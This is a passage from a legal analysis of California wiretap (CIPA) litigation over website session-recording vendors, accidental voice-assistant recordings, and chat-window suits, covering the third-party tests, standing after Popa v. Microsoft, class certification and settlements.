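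The decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it also stated that section 631 applies to internet communications. Judge Jay Bybee, in a concurrence to the Ninth Circuit's *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), blamed the earlier decision for "a raft" of further suits. That earlier decision also made compliance harder for websites, because a session-recording script normally starts when the page loads and a notice beside the "submit" button comes too late.

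The case went back to Breyer, who had to decide in 2023 whether ActiveProspect was a third party. He asked whether it was more like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the friend in *Ribas* who listened on an extension phone. He concluded that a vendor is a third party if it is capable of using the recording for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

Breyer's main argument was that the legislature would have had little reason to write a separate use clause in section 631 if a vendor did not violate the reading clause until it used what it had captured. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* explains this argument through *Ambriz v. Google*, a later suit over AI in call centers in which the judge adopted it. Breyer also argued that the California Supreme Court had never considered a listener's intentions, or what the listener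 did with the information, in deciding whether someone was a third party.

A defender of *Graham* could fairly reply to the first argument that the use clause would not be redundant, because it can also cover someone who never intercepted anything, such as a person who knowingly buys a wiretapped recording. The extension test also does not have to make use an element of the offense. A court can treat use as evidence of whom the vendor was working for, just as what a man standing by a door does with what he hears can help show whether he is a guard or an eavesdropper.

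The capability test still fits the text better, because the reading clause prohibits reading and does not mention purpose. Its weakness is that it treats most online services as third parties, because almost any company that stores readable data for a client could use that data unless it has made itself unable to.

The choice of test matters most at the start of a case, before the visitor has any evidence from the vendor. The extension test requires the visitor to allege some actual use of the data, while under the capability test, quoting terms of service that reserve a right to use it may be enough.

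### One vendor under both tests

Suppose a vendor records a thousand Californians' visits to an online pharmacy without their consent. The vendor's contract lets it use the recordings to improve its own products, but it has never done so.

Under the extension test, the vendor is the pharmacy's tool and has not violated the reading clause. The pharmacy therefore has not aided a violation, and the visitors receive nothing. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party. If the visitors can also prove the rest of the offense, then at one violation per visitor, statutory damages come to $5 million (1,000 × $5,000).

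A contract may forbid the vendor to use the recordings even though its support staff can open them. The result under the extension test does not change. In *Torres*, Breyer held that such a ban is not decisive under the capability test. ActiveProspect let certain "superusers" on its staff open customers' accounts to fix problems. The company pointed out that they could do so only at a customer's request and that its license agreement barred it from using the data for itself. Breyer answered that these limits described the company's policy, not its abilities. ActiveProspect's general terms also weakened its argument by reserving a right to use content it collected.

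If the vendor encrypts the recordings so that only the pharmacy can open them, the vendor should count as a tool under both tests. Breyer distinguished an earlier case on roughly this ground, because only the account holder in that case could grant access. He distinguished another because its data were customer support transcripts rather than medical histories. This second distinction is harder to follow, since a company is just as able to use support transcripts as medical histories.

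### What counts as reading in transit

*Torres* shows that a plaintiff can do well under the capability test and still lose. Prudential, an insurer, and its subsidiary Assurance used an online form to collect people's family details and medical history for life insurance quotes. ActiveProspect's product TrustedForm recorded people's clicks, mouse movements and typing as they filled in the form, and stored them with a "certificate" that let ActiveProspect's customers replay the session. The order describes software that recorded form entries and did not converse with anyone, although Stiehl and colleagues call it a chatbot.

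Breyer ruled in April 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. He declined to find that ActiveProspect was a mere tape recorder, because its superusers could see the recordings. But he granted summary judgment to all three companies because nobody had read the communications in transit.

Breyer's ruling depended on two words in the reading clause, "reads" and "while". He held that "reads" requires some effort to understand the substance of a message. TrustedForm stored its events undeciphered and later reassembled them mechanically. It also detected email addresses and phone numbers and converted them into a standard, scrambled form, but Breyer did not count this as reading because the software only followed preset rules. He also applied "while" strictly, so reading a communication after it arrived did not count. Staff had opened some recordings when customers asked for help, and had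 testified about their contents, but only after the communications had reached the server.

A vendor's capabilities help decide whether it is a third party, but whether it violated the reading clause depends only on what it did, or tried to do, while the message was in transit. The pharmacy's vendor in the example above would therefore probably escape liability under *Torres* too, even in a court that used the capability test.

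The plaintiffs objected that internet messages arrive almost instantly, so nobody could ever read one in transit. Breyer answered with two cases in which plaintiffs had alleged more than storage. Google had allegedly scanned emails in transit for meaning to select advertisements, and Facebook had allegedly received copies of people's browsing and compiled them into profiles. The Google example is convincing, but the Facebook one is less so because a company can compile a profile well after the data arrive.

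*Torres* protects software that records without interpreting, but it is much less helpful to a vendor whose software works out what a person means while the person is still typing. Stiehl and colleagues ask whether a generative AI chatbot can read and understand a message in transit even if transmission is instantaneous. Breyer's definition of reading suggests it can, although a vendor might argue that a language model also only processes text mechanically.

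Three months later the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of ability in *Gutierrez*, a suit over Salesforce's role in running the chat function on the shoe company Converse's website. The plaintiff relied on Salesforce's encryption of messages and a spreadsheet of account logins. The court held that this evidence showed at best that Salesforce "could read" the messages, not that it read them or tried to. The panel did not say whether Salesforce was a third party.

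Judge Vince Chhabria adopted Breyer's approach on October 17, 2025, in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, the suit over Meta's tracking software on a treatment provider's website. The software was the Meta Pixel, which sends a company information about what visitors do on a site (Maatman, Donoho and colleagues, *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA “In-Transit” Liability for Common Website Advertising Technology*, 2025). Covington's *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025) quotes Chhabria as finding that courts had been "all over the map" on the in-transit requirement and that the statute's wording was ambiguous. Because violating section 631 is a crime, he applied the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor.

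Chhabria also made a structural argument, which Mondaq's *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA “In-Transit” Liability for Common Website Advertising Technology* summarizes. Section 632, which separately bans eavesdropping and recording, would be largely redundant if "in transit" covered what a company does with a message after receiving it. Breyer had reasoned in much the same way about the use clause in *Javier*, though his reasoning helped the plaintiff and Chhabria's helped the defendant.

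Lenity may have been the wrong way to resolve the ambiguity, because even Breyer accepted in *Torres* that the legislature wanted courts to read CIPA broadly enough to cover new technology. According to the National Law Review, Chhabria urged the legislature to "erase the board entirely" and write something new.

Plaintiffs can still survive a motion to dismiss by alleging that a third party read their communications before the intended recipient did. In June 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín let a suit against the online pharmacy Express Scripts proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiff alleged Meta learned the contents of his communications with the sign-in page before Express Scripts did. The rulings in *Torres* and *Doe* came after the parties had exchanged evidence, while the Express Scripts plaintiff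 had yet to prove his account.

### No appellate ruling on the split

The Ninth Circuit had several chances in 2025 to choose between the two tests but did not do so. In June it upheld the dismissal of *Thomas*. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms That CIPA Only Applies to Third Party Eavesdropping* explains that the court found Papa John's was protected by the exemption for parties. The plaintiff had alleged that FullStory used its recordings to "fingerprint" visitors and recognize them on other sites. If true, this would probably make FullStory a third party under either test.

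That same month the Ninth Circuit revived *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's*, a suit over session recording on a department store's website. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the trial judge had held that the tool captured only "record" information and not contents. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, and Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Favors Robust Privacy Protections Under CIPA* describes the result as a lower threshold for plaintiffs. Whether keystrokes are contents is a separate question from whether the company receiving them is a third party.

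In October the court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Gen Digital, the maker of a security extension that people had added to their own browsers. The plaintiffs said Gen Digital had intercepted their communications with search engines. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025), the suit failed because they had not adequately alleged that Gen Digital was a third party to those communications.

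Neither these decisions nor *Gutierrez* is binding. In his *Gutierrez* concurrence, Bybee argued that the tapping clause does not apply to the internet and that extending it is a job for the legislature. He suspected that plaintiffs preferred CIPA to California's modern privacy statute because CIPA pays $5,000 per violation and the newer law pays $750. But his argument does not affect the reading clause, which most suits over software depend on.

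State courts could settle the matter, since CIPA is a state law. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* said the California Court of Appeal had not yet addressed how CIPA applies online. In August 2026 that court issued a tentative ruling in *Variety Media v. Superior Court*, but it concerned section 638.51, which covers devices that record routing data. According to Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026), SB 690, the bill to narrow CIPA, leaves sections 631 and 632 unchanged, and plaintiffs are likely to turn to those sections. As of December 2026, no published appellate decision appears to have chosen between the extension test and the capability test.

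### Popa and the need for a concrete injury

The Ninth Circuit did issue a binding decision on standing. Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law after visiting the website of Pet Supplies Plus, which used Clarity, a Microsoft session-recording tool. In August 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* that she lacked standing.

A plaintiff in federal court who has lost no money must show a harm similar to one that courts have traditionally let people sue over. Popa argued in effect that a violation of her privacy was enough. The court answered that there was "no free-roaming privacy right at common law" (quoted in Dempsey, *Ninth Circuit Takes Cautious Approach to Privacy and Data Security Standing*). The common law recognized particular wrongs, such as exposing someone's private affairs, and Popa had identified nothing embarrassing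 or otherwise private that Clarity collected. MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'* quotes Rakoff comparing the monitoring to a store clerk watching shoppers to see which aisles are popular.

The comparison is reasonable for a person browsing dog food. It is weaker for someone typing into a form, since a store clerk does not see what a customer considered saying but did not. The comparison also treats the recording as the shop's own observation, although another company operated the tool.

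Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that *Popa* may make the capability test unenforceable in federal court, because the ability to cause harm is not itself a harm. This overstates the effect of *Popa*, because capability helps decide whether a vendor is a third party, while standing depends on whether the plaintiff was injured. Rakoff objected that the information was innocuous, and he did not require Popa to show that Microsoft had misused it. If a vendor captures a patient's diagnosis but never uses its recordings, the patient may have standing because of what was captured, and the vendor may still be a third party under the capability test.

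*Popa v. Microsoft* severely limits session-recording suits against ordinary shopping sites. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, predicted that most or all of the session-recording cases in the Ninth Circuit would fail. In July 2026, Burns reported in *Post-Popa v. Microsoft, Courts in California Keep the Standing Bar High* that federal judges in California were taking the decision seriously, and gave a suit against the ticket seller SeatGeek as the latest example. Burns works for a law firm that defends companies, but other rulings support this account.

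Some judges have applied *Popa* to sites where the information looks more sensitive. In March 2026, a judge dismissed a suit against UnitedHealthcare by someone who had visited a public page once and submitted no forms, according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare beats website tracking lawsuit*. Those facts are close to the facts in *Popa*. *Timothee v. Meta*, in April, is a harder case. The plaintiffs said that code on food banks' websites sent Meta their addresses and their intention to seek food aid. Many people would be more embarrassed for others to know that they needed food than which insurer's website they had looked at. The judge found no concrete injury and held that the plaintiffs had consented, according to Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026).

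Other judges have ruled more favorably for plaintiffs. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 a Northern District judge allowed nearly all of a suit against OpenX, a registered data broker, to proceed, including claims under section 631 and the Wiretap Act. Plaintiffs can also still sue in state court after *Popa*, because the federal standing requirement does not apply there.

### Federal claims and the Blue Shield dismissal

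In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a proposed class action under the Wiretap Act against the health insurer Blue Shield of California, which had placed Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel on its website. She gave the plaintiffs permission to amend their complaint. MLex's *Federal Wiretap Act claim against Blue Shield dismissed by US federal judge* (2026) reports that she nevertheless found the disclosure of identifiable medical information could be highly offensive and comparable to traditional privacy harms. In *Calif. Wiretap Ruling May Reshape Pixel Tracking Litigation*, Richards, a consultant, criticizes complaints like this one for oversimplifying or misdescribing how browsers work.

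A plaintiff who sues a website's owner under federal law faces problems that CIPA's aiding clause avoids. In March 2026 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed a suit against the clinic chain ZoomCare over its use of Google Analytics. Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026) explains that the plaintiff could not hold ZoomCare liable for getting someone else to intercept her communications. ZoomCare was also protected as a party to those communications, and she had not alleged enough to show that it lost this protection under the crime-tort exception by breaching medical-privacy law.

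In May, a California judge dismissed another federal claim against a website operator for lack of a separate criminal or tortious purpose, according to Mealey's *Privacy Tester's Data-Sharing Suit Partially Dismissed By California Federal Judge* (2026). If that view of the exception prevails, a site's own consent will usually defeat a federal claim, no matter how sensitive the data is.

### Pennsylvania and Massachusetts

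Judges elsewhere have applied differently worded laws to the same technology. Ashley Popa had brought an earlier case in Pennsylvania, *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts*, after shopping on a gift retailer's website that sent data to a marketing company called NaviStone. In 2022 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held that the state's wiretap law exempts direct recipients of a communication only when they are law enforcement. NaviStone therefore could not defeat the claim by arguing that the visitor's browser had communicated with it directly. A California court would have to decide whether NaviStone was a party to the communication, and the extension and capability tests could give different answers, but the Third Circuit did not need either test.

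The same court has since limited these suits in other ways. In *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), it held that a Pennsylvania court had no jurisdiction over a defendant that had not aimed its website-based conduct at the state. Mondaq contrasts this with *Thomas*, in which the Ninth Circuit was willing to let California courts hear claims against out-of-state companies. In August 2025, a few weeks before *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Third Circuit also refused to revive a suit over GameStop's use of Clarity, according to MediaPost.

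Massachusetts's highest court went further than Chhabria. In *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024), a woman alleged that two hospitals had let outside companies track what she read on their websites. The court held that the state's wiretap law clearly protected conversations between people, but that it was unclear whether the law also covered browsing a website. It therefore applied the rule of lenity and ruled for the hospitals. That reasoning might not protect a tool that recorded messages between a patient and a nurse, but it means Massachusetts courts don't have to decide whose tool a session recorder is when a person only browses.

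### Class actions in 2026

For a while, plaintiffs in these suits seemed likely to win permission to sue as a class. Judge Breyer certified a class in *Torres* in November 2024, which Fisher Phillips' *Federal Judge Denies CIPA Lawsuits Class Certification* describes as the first such ruling against a website operator. Another California judge certified a class in May 2025 in a case about a health-tracking app. In 2026, however, judges refused to certify classes in several cases.

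In March, Judge P. Casey Pitts declined to certify a nationwide class of people who said that Meta had collected their data from tax-preparation websites. Fisher Phillips' *California Federal Court’s Denial of Class Certification May Reshape Website Tracking Litigation* attributes the denial to problems with standing and to the need to examine separately whether each person had sued in time, which can depend on when that person learned of the tracking.

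In June, the court in *Ingraham v. Capital One* refused to certify either a nationwide or a California class. The plaintiffs had applied for credit cards on pages that contained tools from Meta, Google and Adobe. Fenwick's *California Federal Court Denies Class Certification in CIPA Pixel-Tracking Case* reports that the judge found individual questions about what data the site had shared, whether each person had consented and whether each had standing. In July, a judge in Los Angeles also refused to certify a class in *Lewis v. Magnite*. Baker Donelson's *CIPA Class Certification Denied* treats that case as a major test of claims over routing data.

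*Popa* makes class certification harder because every member of a class needs an injury to recover damages in federal court. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a California ruling that relied on *Popa* to deny certification, since the court would have had to ask what each visitor had suffered. Plaintiffs' lawyers must stress how private the captured information was to show standing, but the visitors' claims become less alike as the case depends more on what each visitor revealed.

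Claims about a session recorder on a standard form should suit a class action better than claims about one on a general shopping site. Everyone in the *Torres* class had used the same form, with the same health questions. But Capital One's applicants had also filled in forms for a single product, and they still failed to get a class certified. Two people who type the same answers may not send the same data, because a website can change its tools' settings over time and visitors' browsers and privacy settings can affect what leaves the page.

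## 2019 to 2026: Voice assistants that record by mistake

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa sometimes record conversations by accident because the software mistakes an ordinary word for the phrase that activates it. Users sued Apple and Google over these recordings in 2019 and Amazon in 2021.

### How a wake word works and fails

A small program on the device listens for a wake word such as "Hey Google". According to the complaint against Google, as summarized in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020), the device keeps short snippets of sound in temporary memory and overwrites them if it detects no wake word. When it detects one, it starts recording and sends the audio to Google's servers, which carry out the request.

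The program matches a pattern of sound, so similar words can set it off. Google calls such a mistake a "false accept" and Amazon calls it a "false wake". The company's servers may check the match again, but by then the device has already sent the speech out of the house. *LeakyPick* (2020) tested an Amazon Echo Dot by playing it English words about as long as "Alexa", ten times each in the final round, and counting how often each word woke it. Some of the words that woke the device could easily come up in ordinary speech, and it would then stream whatever people said next.

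*Unacceptable, where is my privacy* (2020) compared speakers from several companies by playing them the same recorded audio. The researchers counted a trigger as accidental if the audio contained neither the wake word nor a related word. Amazon's speakers reacted by mistake 99 times when set to "Alexa" and 43 times when set to "Echo". Google Home made 16 mistakes, Apple's HomePod 8 and Microsoft's Cortana 197. A set of noise recordings triggered none of them. These totals are useful for ranking the speakers, but they don't measure how often a speaker wakes by mistake in a home.

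Better figures for that emerged in *Garner v. Amazon*, the suit over Alexa. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), an Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, or roughly once a second, and wrongly wakes about once in a million decisions:

2,400,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes a month

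This fits the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month, or hundreds of millions since Alexa's launch. About 1% of all Alexa recordings are false wakes. Amazon internally called false wakes "exceedingly rare" but declined to call them "very rare" in public because most people would eventually experience one.

### What the plaintiffs alleged

The suits against Google and Apple followed news reports in 2019 that contractors were listening to people's recordings. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reviewed more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings and found 153 conversations that the software had recorded by mistake, some in bedrooms. That share, up to 15%, is far higher than Amazon's 1%, but VRT's sample may not have been typical. Google said that human reviewers analyzed only 0.2% of recordings. The plaintiffs mainly complained that Google kept the mistaken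 recordings, had contractors check them against the software's transcripts, and used them to improve speech recognition and target advertisements.

The plaintiffs in *Lopez v. Apple* made similar allegations about Siri. Foley & Lardner's *Lopez v. Apple* explains that the plaintiffs' first complaint relied on a *Guardian* article reporting that contractors sometimes heard business deals, sexual encounters, and conversations between doctors and patients. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2022) recounts that the plaintiffs in *Garner* alleged that Amazon used recordings Alexa made without a wake word, stored them permanently, and shared them with outsiders, including human reviewers. They also objected that Amazon kept deliberate commands for longer than it needed to answer them.

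### Nobody in the room chose the listener

In the vendor cases, judges use the extension test and the capability test to decide whether a software company is a tool of the business that hired it. These tests make little sense for an accidental recording. If an Amazon speaker starts recording by mistake while two people are talking in their bedroom, neither of them has brought Amazon into the conversation, so there is no deployer whose tool Amazon could be.

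Amazon can still be a party to the conversation when someone deliberately asks Alexa a question, because the person is talking to Amazon's software. In 2022, Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the federal wiretap claims over such commands. But he wrote that where Alexa recorded private conversations without a wake word, one could reasonably see Amazon as "an interloper rather than a party to the communication" (quoted in Law Street Media's *Consumers Score Partial Victory Against Amazon in 'Alexa' Voice Recording Privacy Suit*).

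Section 631, the basis of most website suits, is also of little use here. In the Google case, Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that people talking face to face are not "sending" or "receiving" communications as the reading clause uses those words. Judge Jeffrey White also dismissed the section 631 claim against Apple, and the plaintiffs dropped it. The main remaining wiretap claims were under section 632, which forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and the Wiretap Act's ban on intercepting spoken conversations. Under both laws, the plaintiffs had to show that they could reasonably expect privacy and that the company acted intentionally. The companies could also argue in their defense that the plaintiffs had consented.

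### Can a known mistake be intentional?

Google argued that a false accept is by definition an accident. Freeman answered in May 2020 that an interception may count as intentional if a company knows of the defect that causes it and does nothing. One of her examples was a South Carolina county whose recording system, meant for jail staff, also picked up judges' conversations. A jury found that the county had acted intentionally because it knew the system might be recording the judges and never told them.

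Freeman accepted that the law may tolerate a very small rate of error, since people mishear things too, and she did not hold that every known defect makes a recording intentional. She said the actual error rate would probably matter, which made Google's intent a factual question that she could not settle on a motion to dismiss.

California courts treat a recording as intentional if the defendant wanted to record a confidential conversation or knew "to a substantial certainty" that using the equipment would record one. This rule is awkward to apply to a mass-market product like Alexa. Amazon cannot know which conversations Alexa will record by mistake, but with so many devices in use, it can be practically certain that Alexa will record some. The judges in these cases have not decided whether that certainty is enough to make a particular recording intentional.

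Both Freeman and White gave weight to what the companies did with the recordings afterwards. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2021), White called the issue of intent "close" but let the claims proceed on the theory that Apple knew about the accidental recordings and sent them to contractors instead of deleting them. This reasoning has a gap, because Apple's later use of a recording cannot change whether it meant to make the recording. The later use is more convincing as evidence of motive, since a company that profits from its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. The Wiretap Act separately forbids using an intercepted conversation, but only if the interception was unlawful, so a plaintiff still has to prove intent.

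Google also argued that the ordinary-course exception applied because false accepts are incidental to sending real commands to its servers. Freeman replied that false accepts come from the Assistant malfunctioning, and that she knew of no case applying the exception to a defect. Whether they were unavoidable enough to be "incidental" was again a question of fact.

Amazon had sold recording devices for people's homes while knowing that about one recording in a hundred would be a false wake. Even with evidence before him in March 2026, Lasnik held that whether those interceptions were intentional would have to be decided case by case at trial.

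### Private conversations and overheard ones

Conversations at home are easier to call confidential than forms on a website, but the plaintiffs still had to connect the recordings to themselves. Freeman dismissed the first wiretap claims against Google because the 153 conversations that VRT found were other people's. The plaintiffs had said little about themselves except that they used their devices "repeatedly", and some of those devices were phones, which people often use in public. Freeman said they could proceed without identifying a particular recording if they showed that they often had private conversations near the device and that false accepts were routine. They added detail, and in July 2021 she let the wiretapping claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Claims Trimmed in Google Assistant Proposed Privacy Class Action* (2021).

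The Siri plaintiffs repaired their complaint in much the same way. Three of them described Siri activating by mistake in private settings such as a bedroom, and White held that the setting was enough even though they did not reveal what they had said. Another, John Pappas, said he had talked to his doctor near his device and then received ads for a drug that treats his condition. White found it plausible that Siri was the source, because there are few other ways to overhear people talking in person.

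That inference seems weak to me, since someone who has just discussed an illness with a doctor may well look it up online.

Apple stated in its privacy documents that it did not use Siri recordings to build marketing profiles, but White could not assume this was true because the plaintiffs were challenging those same documents. The case settled before a trial could test the claim.

### The person who set up the device and everyone else

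In May 2022, Lasnik dismissed the wiretap claims of Alexa plaintiffs who had registered a device, because they had agreed to the recording by accepting Amazon's terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). Plaintiffs who lived with someone else's device could continue with their claims.

Amazon wrote its terms to cover anyone who used the device. In his 2026 order, Lasnik refused to enforce them against people who had never accepted them, because using an appliance someone else bought does not bind a person to the buyer's contract. He still ruled against one plaintiff, Michael McNealy, who had bought the device with his wife and let her register it for both of them. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had set up their device, but Amazon could not show that he had acted for her.

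Tesoriero had created a voice profile and told Alexa how to address her, but nothing proved that she knew before suing that it might record her other conversations. After she sued in 2021, she plainly knew, and she kept living with the device. Lasnik therefore held that she had consented to any later false wakes under Washington law, which treats people as consenting if they communicate knowing that they will be recorded. The problem with this rule is that people lose protection as the defect becomes better known, even though someone who knows about false wakes may not own the speaker or be able to make the household unplug it.

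Apple had similarly argued that users consented because Siri alerts them when it activates. White rejected this argument at the pleading stage because noticing some activations did not mean agreeing to them, and Siri might have started recording before the user noticed.

Amazon also argued that false wakes are too short or garbled to be conversations. Lasnik accepted that Washington law excludes unintelligible sounds, but he held that someone would have to examine the recordings one by one.

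### Two settlements and one open case

Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement covering owners of Siri devices whose private conversations it obtained through accidental activations between September 2014 and the end of 2024. White's *Final Approval Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is dated September 22, 2025, but Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, by a law firm that represented the class, dates the approval to October 16. Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. Payments began on January 23, 2026, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

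Google settled for $68 million, and Freeman gave final approval on October 13, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google's devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. The gap reflects Freeman's earlier decisions to certify a class of buyers for claims of breach of contract and unfair competition, and to refuse to certify one for people whose conversations Google recorded by mistake. Google settled before she ruled on its request for summary judgment.

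*Garner* has not settled. In July 2025 Lasnik certified a class under Washington's consumer protection law but refused one for the wiretap claims of people who had not registered a device. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs had offered no way to work out how many unauthorized recordings Amazon had made of each person. In March 2026 he dismissed the consumer claim, partly because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. Tesoriero and two others, from Florida and Maryland, can still pursue their own wiretap claims over false wakes. The plaintiffs asked him in April to reinstate the consumer claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

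### What a settlement settles

Neither Apple nor Google admitted wrongdoing. A judge who approves a class settlement decides whether it is fair, reasonable and adequate for the class members, not whether the company broke the law. The settlement binds the company and the class members who did not opt out, who give up their claims in return for payment, but it sets no precedent for other companies. The class may be certified only for the settlement, as it was in *Lopez*, so a later plaintiff cannot cite the settlement as proof that such a case could go to trial as a class action.

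The sums are a poor guide to what a violation is worth. At CIPA's $5,000 per violation, Google's payment would cover only a small fraction of the people who filed claims:

$68,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 13,600 violations

The discount presumably reflects the risk that the plaintiffs would lose on intent or consent, and the difficulty of suing as a class. Google also had reasons to pay, including the cost of a trial and the small chance of an enormous award.

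The early rulings by Freeman and White are more useful to later plaintiffs because they show how detailed a complaint about accidental recording must be to survive a motion to dismiss. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that a user of Meta's AI glasses has brought a similar claim in California, alleging that the glasses recorded him although he had not said the trigger words. If he accepted terms that disclosed such recordings, Meta can argue that he consented, as Amazon argued about its registered users. That argument would be much weaker against a stranger who was talking to him.

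## 2022 to 2025: Suits over website chat windows

Someone who types into a retailer's chat window knows the retailer will read the message, but may not know another company runs the window. Starting in 2022, plaintiffs sued dozens of retailers over that company's access to the chats.

### Where a chat message goes

Judge Kenly Kiya Kato's 2024 order in *Gutierrez v. Converse* describes a typical arrangement. The shoe company Converse rented its chat software, Service Cloud, from Salesforce, which runs the product on its own computers and gives each client a separate version at its own web address. When a visitor clicked "Contact Us" on Converse's site and opened the chat, the browser connected to an address that Salesforce owned. The message traveled encrypted to Converse's version of Service Cloud, through which a human customer service agent replied. Salesforce's servers kept the transcript,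 and reading it required a password-protected dashboard.

The visitor's messages went directly to Salesforce's servers and stayed there. It is harder to decide whether Salesforce itself received them. A retailer can argue that the visitor was writing to the retailer, which only rents space on those servers, while a plaintiff can argue that Salesforce is able to read the messages.

Vendors also differ in what they do with transcripts. According to the complaint in the Southern District of California's *Jones v. Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2024), the vendor Drift ran the chat window of Peloton, an exercise company, from its own servers. Drift allegedly kept the full conversation, the visitor's internet address, browser and device, and the words that had led its software to pass the visitor to a particular representative. The plaintiff said Drift then used the chats to improve its own products.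 Inside Class Actions' *Courts Reject California Wiretap Claims Based on Website Chat Features* (2023) notes that some judges saw routine storage as a sign that the vendor was an extension of the retailer, and combining chats with other data for resale as a sign of eavesdropping. Using chats to improve software falls somewhere between these two practices.

### Copied complaints and visitors who come to sue

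Judge Jesus Bernal wrote that the Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision in *Javier*, which applied section 631 to the internet, had "opened the floodgates". He counted at least 58 virtually identical chat complaints from a single law firm, Pacific Trial Attorneys, according to Duane Morris' *Five More California Federal Court Decisions Rule Against Plaintiffs* (2023). The Daily Journal's *Online retailer's recording of chat feature doesn't violate privacy act* quotes a statement welcoming the retailer's win that put the total at more than 100 suits and hundreds more demand letters. Demand letters seldom leave a public record, so the number of retailers that paid to avoid a suit is unknown.

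Some plaintiffs sued repeatedly. The insurer Nationwide showed a judge fourteen complaints that Sonya Valenzuela had filed. Tonal, which sells exercise equipment and also used Drift, said that the plaintiff suing it had filed at least six "cookie-cutter complaints", according to Communications Litigation Today's *Wiretap Plaintiff Lacks Viable Statutory Claim Under CIPA, Says Tonal* (2023). Nora Gutierrez, who sued Converse, was a "statutory tester", someone who visits websites to check whether they break a law and sues if they seem to. She sent Converse one message saying she was looking for a particular item, and never bought anything from the site. She testified that she had brought several other suits over chat windows.

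Bernal objected mainly that the complaints contained too few facts. In *Byars v. Hot Topic* (2023), he wrote that if a lawyer can "copy and paste a complaint word-for-word against a new defendant", the complaint almost by definition lacks the facts it needs. He also doubted that the plaintiff had claimed in good faith that more than $5 million was at stake, the threshold for bringing many class actions in federal court. At $5,000 per violation, just over a thousand chats would exceed that threshold. But as Severson quotes him, the complaint did not contain "a single fact about Hot Topic's business" beyond the alleged wiretapping, so he had no basis for estimating the amount at stake.

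Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong was more tolerant in *Valenzuela v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (reproduced on FindLaw). She refused to hold Valenzuela's fourteen complaints against her, relying on a Ninth Circuit disability access decision in which the court warned judges not to doubt people's credibility merely because they sue often.

There is a reasonable case for testers. An ordinary customer cannot see a vendor's servers and has little reason to investigate them, so a ban on secret listening may go unenforced unless somebody looks for violations. CIPA also lets people who have lost nothing recover $5,000, which suggests that the legislature wanted them to sue. The complaints may be similar because many retailers rent the same chat software, although this argument is weaker because the plaintiffs' early complaints did not identify the software.

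Testers may have trouble showing that they did not consent. Kato remarked in a footnote that Gutierrez knew "eavesdropping or wiretapping might be happening" when she used Converse's chat, but did not decide whether that amounted to consent. It probably shouldn't, because a person can suspect a shop of breaking the law without agreeing to it. In a suit against the department store Kohl's, a court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a lack of consent and that visitors did not consent merely by chatting, according to Baker McKenzie's *California Court Decision a Reminder to Review Website Privacy Practices* (2024).

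Standing is a bigger obstacle in federal court. In April 2023 one judge found that Arisha Byars, who had sued several retailers, had no standing against Sterling Jewelers because she did not claim to have disclosed anything sensitive. Three months later, Judge Dana Sabraw of the Southern District of California held in *Garcia v. Build.com, Inc.* that secretly intercepting a chat was enough of an injury. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Popa v. Microsoft* supports the first judge's view, and a tester who has only asked about a pair of shoes will struggle to show standing under it. Sabraw pointed out that a plaintiff who loses on standing can bring the same claims in state court, whereas a loss on the merits is final. A retailer with a strong defense may therefore prefer not to contest standing.

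### Suing the retailer for helping

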